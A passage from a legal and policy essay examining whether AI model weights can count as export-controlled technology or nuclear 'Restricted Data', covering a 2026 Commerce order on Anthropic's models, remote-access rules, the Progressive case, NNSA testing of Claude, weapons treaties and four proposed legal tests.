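The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic also had a plausible argument under the EAR's exclusion for published software. This argument seems weaker, because the exclusion depends on people being free to copy the software and pass it on. Anthropic had made Fable's answers widely available, but nobody outside the company could do that with the model itself.

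### Is remote access an export?

Until June, the Bureau had generally held that providing computing power over the internet is not subject to the EAR. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes a 2009 advisory opinion that reached this conclusion. The Bureau reaffirmed it in 2014. Mayer Brown mentions a further opinion from 2011 and says that companies have relied widely on all three, which were still on the Bureau's website at the end of June 2026.

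The Bureau had taken a similar position on software. As Wiley summarises it, a company does not export a program by letting people abroad use it on an American server, as long as they can't download it and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

With an AI model, whether that last condition is met depends on what the answer contains. If an employee in Toronto asks Fable to shorten a contract, she receives nothing controlled, and under the Bureau's earlier view there is no export. If she asks for an unpublished method of making a listed item and gets a correct answer, she has received controlled technology, and whoever sent it can't rely on the earlier opinions. The opinions are therefore a strong argument against the ban on all foreign access, though they give little support to the claim that a company may send any answer it likes. To rely on the content of the answers,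 Commerce would have had to identify the controlled information that the models could provide, which would have again raised the question of what item that information was for.

Mayer Brown finds further support for the old position in the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the Bureau regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The argument is that Congress would not need to grant this power if Commerce already had it. This has some force, but a bill is evidence only of what its supporters think, and legislators sometimes propose laws to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has. The bill was still pending when the firm wrote on 30 June.

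### Who exports an answer

If an answer contains controlled technology, the exporter has to get the licence. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". When Boeing ships aircraft parts to a foreign buyer, for example, Boeing is the exporter. The ITAR don't define the term, but according to Just Security, it also means whoever controls the export and carries it out there.

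Just Security treats the company that runs the model as the exporter because the foreign user only receives the answer, like the customer who orders the aircraft parts. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic, which is consistent with that view.

Responsibility for an export is harder to assign when the model's user works for a business customer. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. When one of them asks the model a question, Anthropic generates the answer and sends it. But Legion decides which employees have accounts, and it knows where they work and perhaps what passports they hold, so each company controls part of the export. Just Security's conclusion covers only cases where the same company develops and deploys the model, so it doesn't settle this one.

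Commerce did not have to resolve the matter in June, because it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving *any* foreign person access. The exemption of 26 June specifically covered the trusted partners' foreign employees, which suggests the department considered Anthropic responsible for access by its customers' staff. If so, an AI company would need to know the nationality of people it has never dealt with. Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say it may collect information on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes it did this so that it could comply.

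### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic chose to negotiate with the government, but Legion sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion also planned to seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026).

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and the model was integral to its platform. It argued that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow. A ruling might have settled whether Commerce can treat an AI model as controlled technology, or at least whether letting a Canadian use one is an export.

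Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented Legion. The court therefore made no ruling, and Commerce's theory remains untested.

The episode may still affect what companies do. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June, at the government's request, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of trusted partners. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in this way. The government can make an informal request without a legal theory of what a model is, and a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products for 18 days has good reason to agree.

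### Remote access to chips

The regulation that repealed 4E091 in November 2026 also restricts remote access to computing power. Chinese companies had been able to rent time in other countries on American chips that they could not have imported. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wanted to bring the rules on remote use closer to the existing rules on shipping the chips.

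An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their parent companies, have headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. One class of controlled chips in the 2025 rule starts at 4,800 units each, so 2,500 of those chips would reach the threshold, as would a smaller number of faster ones. Data centres that already supply this much have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

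The licence requirement applies to physical chips, so Commerce did not have to claim that the remote customer receives an export. This makes the November rule easier to defend legally than the June letter, at least for future shipments. Morrison Foerster says Commerce also made contestable claims about the legality of earlier arrangements. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the Bureau's old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

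The rule did not replace 4E091 with any new control on models. Whether a data centre's owner needs a licence depends on who its customers are and how much computing power they get, regardless of which models they run.

### Controlling what a model can do

In June, officials were reportedly worried that Mythos and Fable could find software flaws that nobody had found before. No training document describes such a flaw, so Anthropic could not have fixed the problem by removing a few hazardous files from its training data. The same is true of the formulas that a model can derive from high-school chemistry.

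Hoefer distinguishes two ways for a government to decide which abilities to control. It can act only when a model lets an adversary do something that other available models do not, or whenever a model has a sensitive ability, however common. The 2025 rule partly took the first approach, since it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Anthropic relied on the same idea when it said that other models could match what Mythos had done.

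Controlling an ability that is already widespread hurts American companies and their customers while doing little to stop a determined attacker. But a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act too late, because it cannot take the ability back once it has spread. Hoefer also suspects that agencies will gradually start controlling any sensitive ability, because that is easier than tracking what every other model in the world can do.

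That drift seems particularly hard to justify for closed models. Commerce shut off foreign access to Mythos and Fable within hours and restored it less than three weeks later, which it could not have done with weights that people had already downloaded. The argument for acting on incomplete evidence is much stronger when a developer is about to publish the weights, yet the 2025 rule exempted those models.

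Neither approach requires the government to decide whether a model contains controlled information. Commerce could restrict a model that has memorized nothing, and its decision to lift the restrictions on Mythos is not evidence that the weights are free of controlled technical data. Mayer Brown offers a narrow reading of the June letter, in which Commerce was responding to what these two models could do, not claiming authority over AI models in general.

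The firm suggests that Commerce could instead identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category on its list. Developers would then know the threshold before releasing a model. Hoefer notes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests leading models, sometimes with their safeguards removed, but that no published standard links the results to particular restrictions. Without such a standard, the Seattle company can check its weights against the ordinary definitions, decide that it needs no licence, copy the weights to Singapore, and still receive a letter the next day.

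## Nuclear secrets, classified training data and weapons treaties

The EAR generally stop covering information once someone lawfully publishes it. American law on nuclear weapons is stricter. It can make information secret from the moment a person produces it, even if she has no security clearance and used only library books, and the information can stay secret after publication. An AI developer could therefore hold a secret file without ever having seen a classified document.

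### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The definition also covers data on producing special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when the government declassifies it or moves it to another category.

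The definition covers facts as well as documents. In the U.S. Code, the "design" of a weapon includes plans and drawings, the information in them, and related research data. The Energy Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), define information as "facts, data, or knowledge, as opposed to the medium" that holds it, and classified matter as "anything in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information". A weights file is electronic, so whether it is classified matter depends on whether it contains or reveals classified information.

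Most American secrets are secret because an official decided they should be. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that Restricted Data needs no such decision, which is why specialists call it "born classified" or "born secret". A private scientist without a clearance may produce Restricted Data that she has no right to keep. The Act forbids her to pass it to people without authorisation, though it doesn't forbid her to discover it.

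Other hazardous subjects have no equivalent rule. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) quotes President Carter's 1978 order on ordinary secrets, which barred officials from classifying most private research unless it drew on secret information or the government acquired an interest in it. The current order also covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If a company's model derives a dangerous fact about a virus from public papers, the fact isn't born secret.

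The Energy Department applies the definition of Restricted Data more narrowly than its wording suggests. It presumes that basic physics, chemistry and mathematics are unclassified, along with general descriptions of how countries produce nuclear material, and that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data. For new information, officials ask whether its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk, and they cannot classify it if they have significant doubt. A model's ability to explain fission therefore doesn't mean it contains Restricted Data.

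Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify privately produced information, and they must do so in writing and publish a notice. Quist reports that the Secretary first used this power in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers. The department's director of classification later told Secrecy News of at least one other case, also involving lasers.

It's unclear what status such information has before the Secretary signs anything. Quist argues that the department's rules are wrong to treat classification as an official's choice, because the Act already classifies everything within the definition. The rules presume that new information within the definition is classified until an official has reviewed it. On either view, a developer could hold Restricted Data that nobody in government knows about.

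### Why public sources are no safe harbour

Training a model only on public web pages does not guarantee that the training data contains nothing classified. Under the department's rules, public books and websites may contain information that is still secret, because an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify it. Publicity does help the developer, because officials consider how widely known a fact is when they decide whether to classify it.

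People with clearances must not confirm that a public document is accurate or contains Restricted Data, because this would tell readers which of many claims to believe. The rule is sensible, but it hinders an AI company that wants to filter nuclear secrets out of its training data, because the people who know which pages contain them can't ordinarily tell the company.

For decades the government rarely had to test these powers in court, because people did what it asked. In March 1950, for example, *Scientific American* deleted several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. Quist counts only one lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply.

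### United States v. Progressive

That lawsuit began in 1979, when Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article about the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources. On 27 February the managing editor sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details.

The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data. Officials warned the editors that publication would harm the United States and offered to help rewrite the secret portions so the rest could appear. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

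The government's lawyers conceded that some of the information in the article was already public, but said the rest had never been published. They argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The magazine answered that any diligent person could have found the material, and that the public needed it to judge the government's secrecy.

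In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He found ideas in the article that he could not find in the public record, and he gave weight to the skill it had taken to recognise what was relevant and ask the right questions. He gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry, but that it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster.

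He then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war. He offered the parties mediation, and then issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applied until a full trial.

The case never went to trial. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen that also disclosed the secret. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

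*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) is weak precedent. One trial judge made a temporary order after deciding that the government would probably win. The decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit consists of little more than the word "dismissed". No higher court reviewed the trial judge's reasoning, and other judges don't have to follow it.

The ruling is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Warren found that the article contained unpublished ideas, so he did not have to decide whether the government could suppress facts that anyone could read in a library. The strongest support for the power to suppress such facts comes from the Act's wording and the department's rules.

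### Weights that are born secret

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson apply the doctrine to AI. They argue that a model's answer may communicate Restricted Data even if the model assembled it from public sources, as Morland did, and that there is a "high chance" of liability in that case. The comparison with Morland is good, but their estimate seems too confident when the only ruling is a temporary one from 1979.

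They also suggest that an open-weight model may be born secret from the moment training encodes nuclear information in it, if the public can retrieve that information. Perhaps only the weights responsible for the information would be secret. If a company keeps the model closed and can stop it from revealing the information, perhaps only its outputs would be secret.

The suggestion about classifying particular weights is hard to apply because a fact may have no single location in the model. An official would have no reliable way to tell which of the 70 billion numbers in a file hold the secret and should be classified.

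The distinction between open and closed models is more useful, but it seems to concern communication rather than what the weights contain. Suppose two companies have identical weights files, and one publishes its copy while the other keeps its copy on a private server behind an output filter. If the first file contains a weapon design, so does the second, just as a classified report remains classified when it is locked in a safe.

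A filter makes it less likely that the second company will communicate the design to anyone, and the Act's main criminal provision punishes communication. But the company's engineers can probably run the model without the filter, and few of them are likely to have nuclear clearances. If the weights contain Restricted Data, sharing the file within the company might be an unauthorised disclosure.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to set thresholds for when a model raises these questions and to tell developers how to test for them. They worry that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. They also argue that the Act may override state legislation on nuclear information, such as parts of SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed.

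### Knowledge and intent

Section 2274 of the Act, which the government used against *The Progressive*, makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it that way. Holding the data by accident isn't enough for a conviction. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model almost certainly has no such intent, so the dispute would be over what it had reason to believe.

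Zhang and Henderson read Warren as inferring this from the information itself. Once the government had shown that the article was dangerous, he assumed the editors had reason to believe it was. They add that AI companies have made the government's task easier by warning about nuclear risks. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that models were substantially closer to posing real risks in this area.

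They may be reading too much into the ruling. Warren found that officials telephoned the editors and then met them to explain that publication would help other countries build hydrogen bombs, so the editors had specific warnings about a specific text. An AI company that says future models might be dangerous hasn't been told that the file it is about to publish contains a weapon design. If general warnings were enough, a company that tested carefully and reported its worries would be in more legal danger than one that never tested.

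A company would have a much weaker argument if it had found what appeared to be a detailed design in its tests, or if officials had told it that they had found one. Publishing the weights after that would be more like what *The Progressive* tried to do.

### Proving that a secret is in the weights

To show that weights contain Restricted Data, the government would need to extract the information and show that it came from the model, so the prompt must not supply the answer. Typing a secret into an ordinary commercial chatbot would also disclose the secret to the company that runs it.

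The government would then have to show that the answer was Restricted Data and not a plausible invention. Only people with clearances could compare it with the real design, and an expert who confirmed in open court that the answer was correct would reveal the secret. In the *Progressive* case, the defendants could not read Warren's later opinion on whether to lift the injunction because it was classified. An AI developer might similarly lose a case without learning which answer had made its model illegal.

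It would be easiest to prove that weights contain a secret if a model gave the same correct, unpublished details however the tester phrased the question. Otherwise, the correct answer would have to stand out from the wrong ones, as Mia Müller's address did. If a model worked out the answer from ordinary physics, it might be impossible to say that the secret was in the weights before anybody asked. The case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, shows the difficulty. In 1976 he designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work.

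### The First Amendment

Courts strongly presume that an order stopping publication in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed for a few exceptions, such as reports of troop movements in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren treated the hydrogen-bomb article as comparable to a report of troop movements. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the government can use a prior restraint to keep a privately discovered fact secret.

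A developer would first have to persuade a judge that publishing weights is a form of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits weights less well, since people can't read them. But if the government argues that weights are only a machine and express nothing, it will have a harder time explaining how publishing them communicates Restricted Data. It could answer that people can learn a secret from a machine even if the machine isn't anyone's speech.

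An order against a model would also be far broader than the one against *The Progressive*. Warren blocked only the article's technical portions and thought the magazine could make its argument without them. To suppress one design in a weights file, a judge might have to suppress the entire model, including its uses in translation and medicine. The developer could offer to train a new version without the nuclear material, but the training would be very expensive.

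*Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal framework for restricting dangerous AI, treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research itself. Congress would presumably have to pass a new law to classify it, since the Act covers nuclear information and not AI methods in general.

### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, can compare a model's answers with real secrets. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, it began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme that ran until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading model in a top-secret environment. Neither organisation published the findings, so the public doesn't know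 whether either model produced Restricted Data.

Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it and the NNSA had built a classifier, a separate program that reads conversations and flags those that appear to be about developing nuclear weapons. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to write artificial conversations for training and testing the program. In early tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful examples and flagged none of the harmless ones. That is a good result, but the test was too small to measure rare mistakes well. Even if 300 harmless examples produced no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

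The classifier doesn't change Claude's weights, so it can't show what they contain. Stewart points out that such classifiers need examples of the answers they are supposed to catch, and that they may work less well in languages with little training data.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, made a more basic objection in *Wired* in 2025. She argued that if nobody had trained Claude on sensitive nuclear material, a failure to get secrets out of it would not show that the testers had asked the right questions, because the model might have learned none. She thought a classifier built on such an inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be insufficient.

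Anthropic replied that it was building safeguards for the risks of future models. That is a reasonable defence of the classifier, which may be useful even if today's models contain little hazardous information, but it doesn't address Khlaaf's point about the tests. The NNSA could partly address that point by training a copy of a model on invented technical facts and checking whether its testers could find them without being told what they were. If the testers succeeded, their failure to find real secrets in the original model would be stronger evidence that it contains none.

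The reason for the failure matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to worry about this particular model. A model without the secrets is as reassuring as one that reliably doesn't reveal them, and much more reassuring if the weights are open. But nobody can assume Claude's training data contained no secrets, since some may be on the open web.

Other developers have even less information to work with. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading AI companies, reports that developers often lack the classified information they would need to design realistic tests. The Forum's workshops therefore concentrated on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian plants. The experts it consulted regarded material, ahead of knowledge, as the main obstacle to building a bomb. This is a good reason to guard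 nuclear material more closely than model weights, but it is less reassuring about a government that already has the material, which was the kind of reader Warren worried about.

### Models trained on classified documents

As with the contractor's model in Ohio, it is easier to argue that a model contains secrets if somebody deliberately trained it on them. A weapons laboratory might, for example, fine-tune an open-weight model on thousands of classified reports so that its physicists can ask questions about old experiments. The laboratory would then have to decide how to mark the new file.

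Derivative classification applies when someone uses existing secrets to make something new. An analyst who summarises a secret report in her own words has to classify the summary. Under the Energy Department's rules, this covers information that people have "incorporated, paraphrased, restated, or generated in new form". Weights are a new form, and the rule doesn't require the original wording. If the laboratory's model can give the results of a secret experiment, its weights should be classified.

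An authorised reviewer normally makes this decision with a classification guide, which lists the facts that are secret, or with a marked source document. She can compare a written summary with the guide line by line, but she can't read a weights file, and even a long list of questions put to the model might miss something. The laboratory's safest course is to give the file the highest classification of anything in its training data. The rules already require something similar for unreviewed drafts, which staff must protect at the highest level the contents might need.

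A model trained entirely on *unclassified* reports might also become classified. The rules recognise two ways in which this can happen:

- **Association:** two or more unclassified facts make a classified statement when someone combines them in a particular way.
- **Compilation:** a large number of unclassified items become classified because of how someone selected or arranged them, or how complete the collection is.

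If a laboratory gathered every unclassified paper on one weapon component and trained a model on them, a reviewer might classify both the collection and the model. Officials normally mark each paragraph of a secret document separately, but they mark a compilation only as a whole, because the secret is in the combination. This suits model weights, which have no paragraphs to mark. Classification by compilation suits a general chatbot less well, because training on a large part of the internet involves little of the selection that makes a compilation revealing.

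The department's definitions don't mention AI models, and there is little public guidance on how to mark one. Wendin Smith, an NNSA official, spoke to Axios about AI's ability to generate "outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". That leaves open whether the NNSA would classify the model weights that produced them.

In older cases, officials classified objects with no writing on them. The House committee describes radar-absorbing tiles that a Michigan company made for the F-111 aircraft in the 1960s. The tiles were classified, apparently because a laboratory could have analysed them to learn how they responded to radar. By 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of secret scrap. Melting it would have contaminated the furnace with metal that kept some of its secret properties, so the furnace would have become classified too.

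The same report describes a wartime Navy paint that kept ships' hulls clean. A Navy lawyer said he could give anyone a barrel of it and defy them to work out, within a reasonable time, how to make it. But the patent application had to be secret because it was "a book which tells the complete story".

If an outsider can get the secret out of a model by asking it questions for an afternoon, the weights file should be classified, as the tiles were. If years of work would yield only scattered hints, the file is more like the barrel of paint. Better extraction methods could move a model from the second group to the first without any change to its weights.

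Laboratories can also limit how much they have to classify. The rules encourage authors to put secrets in a separate addendum so that the rest of a document can be public. Similarly, a common fine-tuning method saves its changes in a small separate file and leaves the original weights unchanged. A laboratory could then classify the small file and keep treating the open-weight model as unclassified. The combination would be classified whenever someone loaded both on the same computer.

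### The nuclear and biological weapons treaties

American secrecy law doesn't bind a developer in Paris who has no connection with the United States. International agreements might fill part of that gap, but they mostly bind governments, which must then pass their own laws. None of the main agreements mentions model weights.

Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five recognised nuclear powers agree not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" other countries to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article II, the other countries agree not to seek or receive such help. The words "in any way" are broad enough to include sharing knowledge. If a nuclear power gave a non-nuclear government its weapon designs, either as files or in the weights of a model trained on them, it would be hard to argue that this was not assistance.

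By contrast, a company that publishes a general-purpose model isn't a party to the treaty and isn't helping any particular country. Article IV also commits governments to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy, so they can't treat all nuclear knowledge as forbidden assistance.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 takes a similar approach. Article III prohibits governments from transferring biological weapons to anyone and from helping any country or international organisation make them. The ban on transfers covers agents, weapons and equipment, so model weights would more naturally fall under the ban on assistance. Article IV requires each government to prevent anyone in its territory from developing such weapons. Article X protects the exchange of biological information for peaceful purposes. The convention has no inspectors to examine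 laboratories or models.

Both treaties deal mainly with help to governments. In April 2004, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which addresses help to terrorists and other private groups and binds all UN members. Governments must not help such groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must outlaw any attempt to assist them. They must also control "related materials", including through export rules.

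The resolution's definition of related materials includes technology that could be used to design or produce these weapons, if the technology is covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or included on a national control list. Weights could fall under this definition if they contain such technology. But each government decides what controls are appropriate, so two countries could treat the same model differently and both claim to comply. In Resolution 2325, adopted in 2016, the Council encouraged governments to control intangible transfers of technology, which involve no physical shipment. Uploading a weights file would be an intangible transfer if the file contains such technology.

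The Australia Group provides the more detailed lists for chemical and biological items. Its members agree on what to control, but the agreement isn't legally binding, and each member applies the controls through its own export laws. They extended the controls to intangible transfers in 2002. Their definition of technology is close to Wassenaar's and covers both technical data and technical assistance, such as instruction and consulting.

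Export controls on technical assistance fit a model's answers better than its weights. Stewart warns that if a foreign user describes a problem with a controlled process and a chatbot diagnoses it, this may breach those controls. For export controls to cover the weights, the weights would have to count as technical data. The case for that is good if they have memorized a production manual, but much weaker if they only give the model a general ability to find faults.

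The Australia Group also excludes technology in the public domain and basic scientific research. A member government might therefore conclude that, as under the EAR, its rules no longer cover a weights file once a developer has published it. The Energy Department could still consider the same file secret, because under its rules a leaked weapon design remains Restricted Data no matter how widely it has spread.

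## Four legal tests for treating weights as the material they were trained on

Anyone who wants the law to treat a weights file like a weapons manual has to explain what makes the two alike. The rules that courts, regulators and export officials already use suggest four possible tests, which can produce different results for the same file.

### Inheritance, retrieval, enablement and design

Under an *inheritance* test, weights have the legal status of whatever the developer trained them on. If the training data included a secret report, the weights are secret, and nobody needs to examine them to decide this. A weapons laboratory applies this test as a precaution when it marks a model with the highest classification in its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for biology. Researchers would train models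 on the most hazardous data inside secure computing facilities, which would "bar the export of raw model weights". The proposal doesn't say that the weights are the data, but the practical effect on a researcher who wanted to remove them would be much the same.

Under a *retrieval* test, weights contain whatever a person can get out of them with reasonable effort. The Munich judges in the GEMA cases reasoned roughly this way, as do data-protection regulators when they consider which means of identification people are reasonably likely to use. Zhang and Henderson suggest that open weights may be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from them.

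An *enablement* test depends on what people can do with the file, wherever the ability came from. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic is the nearest example for AI. New Jersey applies this kind of test to 3D-printed guns, making it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a firearm. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that this law is too vague. Whether a file can make a printer produce a gun is a question of fact, which juries routinely decide. Deciding whether a chatbot "can" produce a weapon would be harder, because a model might make a chemist slightly faster or save a beginner one mistake out of ten.

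A *design* test depends on the developer's purpose. Under the EAR, the test is whether a company specially designed its software for a listed item. SIPRI's suggestion to look for evidence of intention at each stage of development is another version. A design test would cover a targeting model but not a general chatbot.

### Four invented models

Suppose that four American organisations have each trained a model:

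- A university in Texas trains a general model on published scientific papers. The model explains the methods in them well but adds nothing new.
- The defence contractor in Ohio fine-tunes a model on its controlled drawings, and the model gives the engineers correct dimensions.
- A company in Boston removes every document about one controlled production method from its training data. The model can still work out the missing steps from ordinary chemistry.
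- A developer in Denver discovers that its training data included leaked military manuals that are still controlled. It applies unlearning until the model fails every question about them, and then publishes the weights.

The table shows whether each test would treat the weights as controlled.

| Test | Texas: public papers | Ohio: controlled drawings | Boston: filtered data | Denver: after unlearning |
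|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retrieval | No | Yes | Yes, if working a fact out counts | Yes, if retraining counts as reasonable effort |
| Enablement | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if users are likely to retrain it |
| Design | No | Yes | No | No |

Only the enablement test might cover the Texas model. Its training data is all public, so there is no controlled information to inherit or retrieve. But a model that explains a paper and spots a user's errors may help a would-be poisoner much more than a library holding the same paper. Whether that is enough to meet the test depends on whether the model is compared with a library or with other chatbots, which may help just as much.

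All four tests cover the Ohio model, but they would give different results if the example changed slightly. If the fine-tuning had worked so poorly that the model got the dimensions wrong, the file would be useless to a spy, but the inheritance and design tests would still cover it. If the contractor had used the drawings only to teach the model how to lay out a parts list, the design test might not cover the file, even if it still held the dimensions.

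The inheritance test can't cover the Boston model, because a model can't inherit the status of a document that the company left out of its training data. The enablement test does cover it, because a user can still get the production method from the model. The result of the retrieval test depends on whether weights "contain" what a model can work out. If they do, the test becomes hard to distinguish from enablement, and it may cover any model with enough knowledge of chemistry. If they don't, an inspector has to determine whether the model remembered an answer or worked it out, and the answer can be identical in both cases.

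In Denver, the developer gets no credit for unlearning under the inheritance test. Even a perfect method of erasing knowledge would leave the file controlled, because it can't change what the model was trained on. Under the retrieval test, the result depends on how much effort is reasonable. The model would be cleared if only prompting counted, but might not be if some retraining counted too, since O'Brien and colleagues found that retraining on even ordinary Wikipedia articles could bring hidden knowledge back. It seems right to count retraining for open weights, because users routinely retrain them for innocent reasons.

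The design test clears the Denver model because the developer wanted a general chatbot and tried to remove the manuals. This is fair to the developer, but it doesn't address any manuals still in the weights.

### Why a copyright ruling would not settle the matter

If the Munich appeal court upheld the judgment against OpenAI, developers would find it harder to argue in Germany that a file of numbers cannot hold a work. That would help a government that wanted to treat weights as a controlled document, but the judgment would still establish only that certain models contain the lyrics to nine songs. A win for OpenAI would not establish that weights contain no hazardous information. A court could decide that lyrics scattered across a model's weights are not a "reproduction" under copyright law, even if an engineer could still get correct tolerances for a missile part from the same kind of file.

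A model doesn't need to store a text word for word to be dangerous, because a paraphrase of a method works as well as the original. The most useful part of a document may also be very short, such as a single temperature or tolerance. Copyright doesn't protect a number like that, and extraction tests would miss it even if the model had memorized it, since even ten tokens are too few to distinguish memorization from a good guess.

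Word-for-word storage isn't enough to make a model dangerous either. The manual might be out of date, or it might have been wrong in the first place. A copy with 99% of the words right could easily infringe copyright, but the procedure may fail if the other 1% includes the quantities. Memorization tests also usually supply part of the original text, which somebody looking for a secret manual doesn't have. (The law may control a useless manual all the same, since a drawing doesn't stop being technical data when the part goes out of production.)

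A novel stays under copyright after it is published, whereas the EAR generally stop covering technology once somebody has lawfully published it. Researchers have had the most success extracting famous text from models. That text appears all over the web, so export controls are least likely to cover it.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized, but they limit that claim to the meaning of "copies" in the US Copyright Act. They take no position on how courts should decide the pending lawsuits, and they cite Carlini's warning against drawing hasty legal conclusions from technical findings about memorization. Applying their conclusion to weapons law would require a separate argument.

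### Should the law treat weights like documents?

One argument for doing so is that a developer can still publish a harmless model later if a regulator wrongly holds it back, but nobody can recall weights that contain a weapon design once a regulator has allowed their release. Zhang and Henderson want official evaluations to cover open-weight models for this reason, along with systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research.

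This is a good reason to be careful before releasing weights, but it isn't evidence about what the weights contain. A government could require tests or a delay before publication without declaring the file a secret document. The argument is also much weaker for weights that stay on the developer's computers, although somebody might steal them.

Consistency seems a better argument. A scan or translation of a drawing needs the same licence as the original, so a company that needs a licence to send its drawings abroad shouldn't be able to avoid the licence by sending a model trained on them.

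A scan keeps nearly all of a document, but a model may keep none of a document it was trained on. A leaked report of 10,000 tokens would make up about one part in 1.5 billion of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. If the model learned nothing from the report, there is little reason to treat the weights as the report. A supporter of the rule could correctly reply that one secret paragraph makes a whole document secret, but an official can black out that paragraph and release the rest, which nobody knows how to do reliably with weights. The consistency argument is therefore strong for the contractor in Ohio, which chose the drawings so that the model would learn them, but weak for a model trained on much of the web.

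A strict American rule may also achieve little if developers elsewhere publish equally capable models, since an attacker could download one from a company such as Alibaba instead. This is a strong objection to controls on general models, but a weak one to controls on the contractor's model, because no foreign company has a model trained on the contractor's unpublished drawings.

Proof would be difficult under any legal test that depends on what the weights contain. The inheritance test's main practical advantage is that it doesn't require examining the weights, but a developer that trained on trillions of tokens may not know whether a controlled document was among them. Putting the burden of proof on developers, as European data-protection regulators do, would not solve the problem, because no set of technical tests can rule out every attack.

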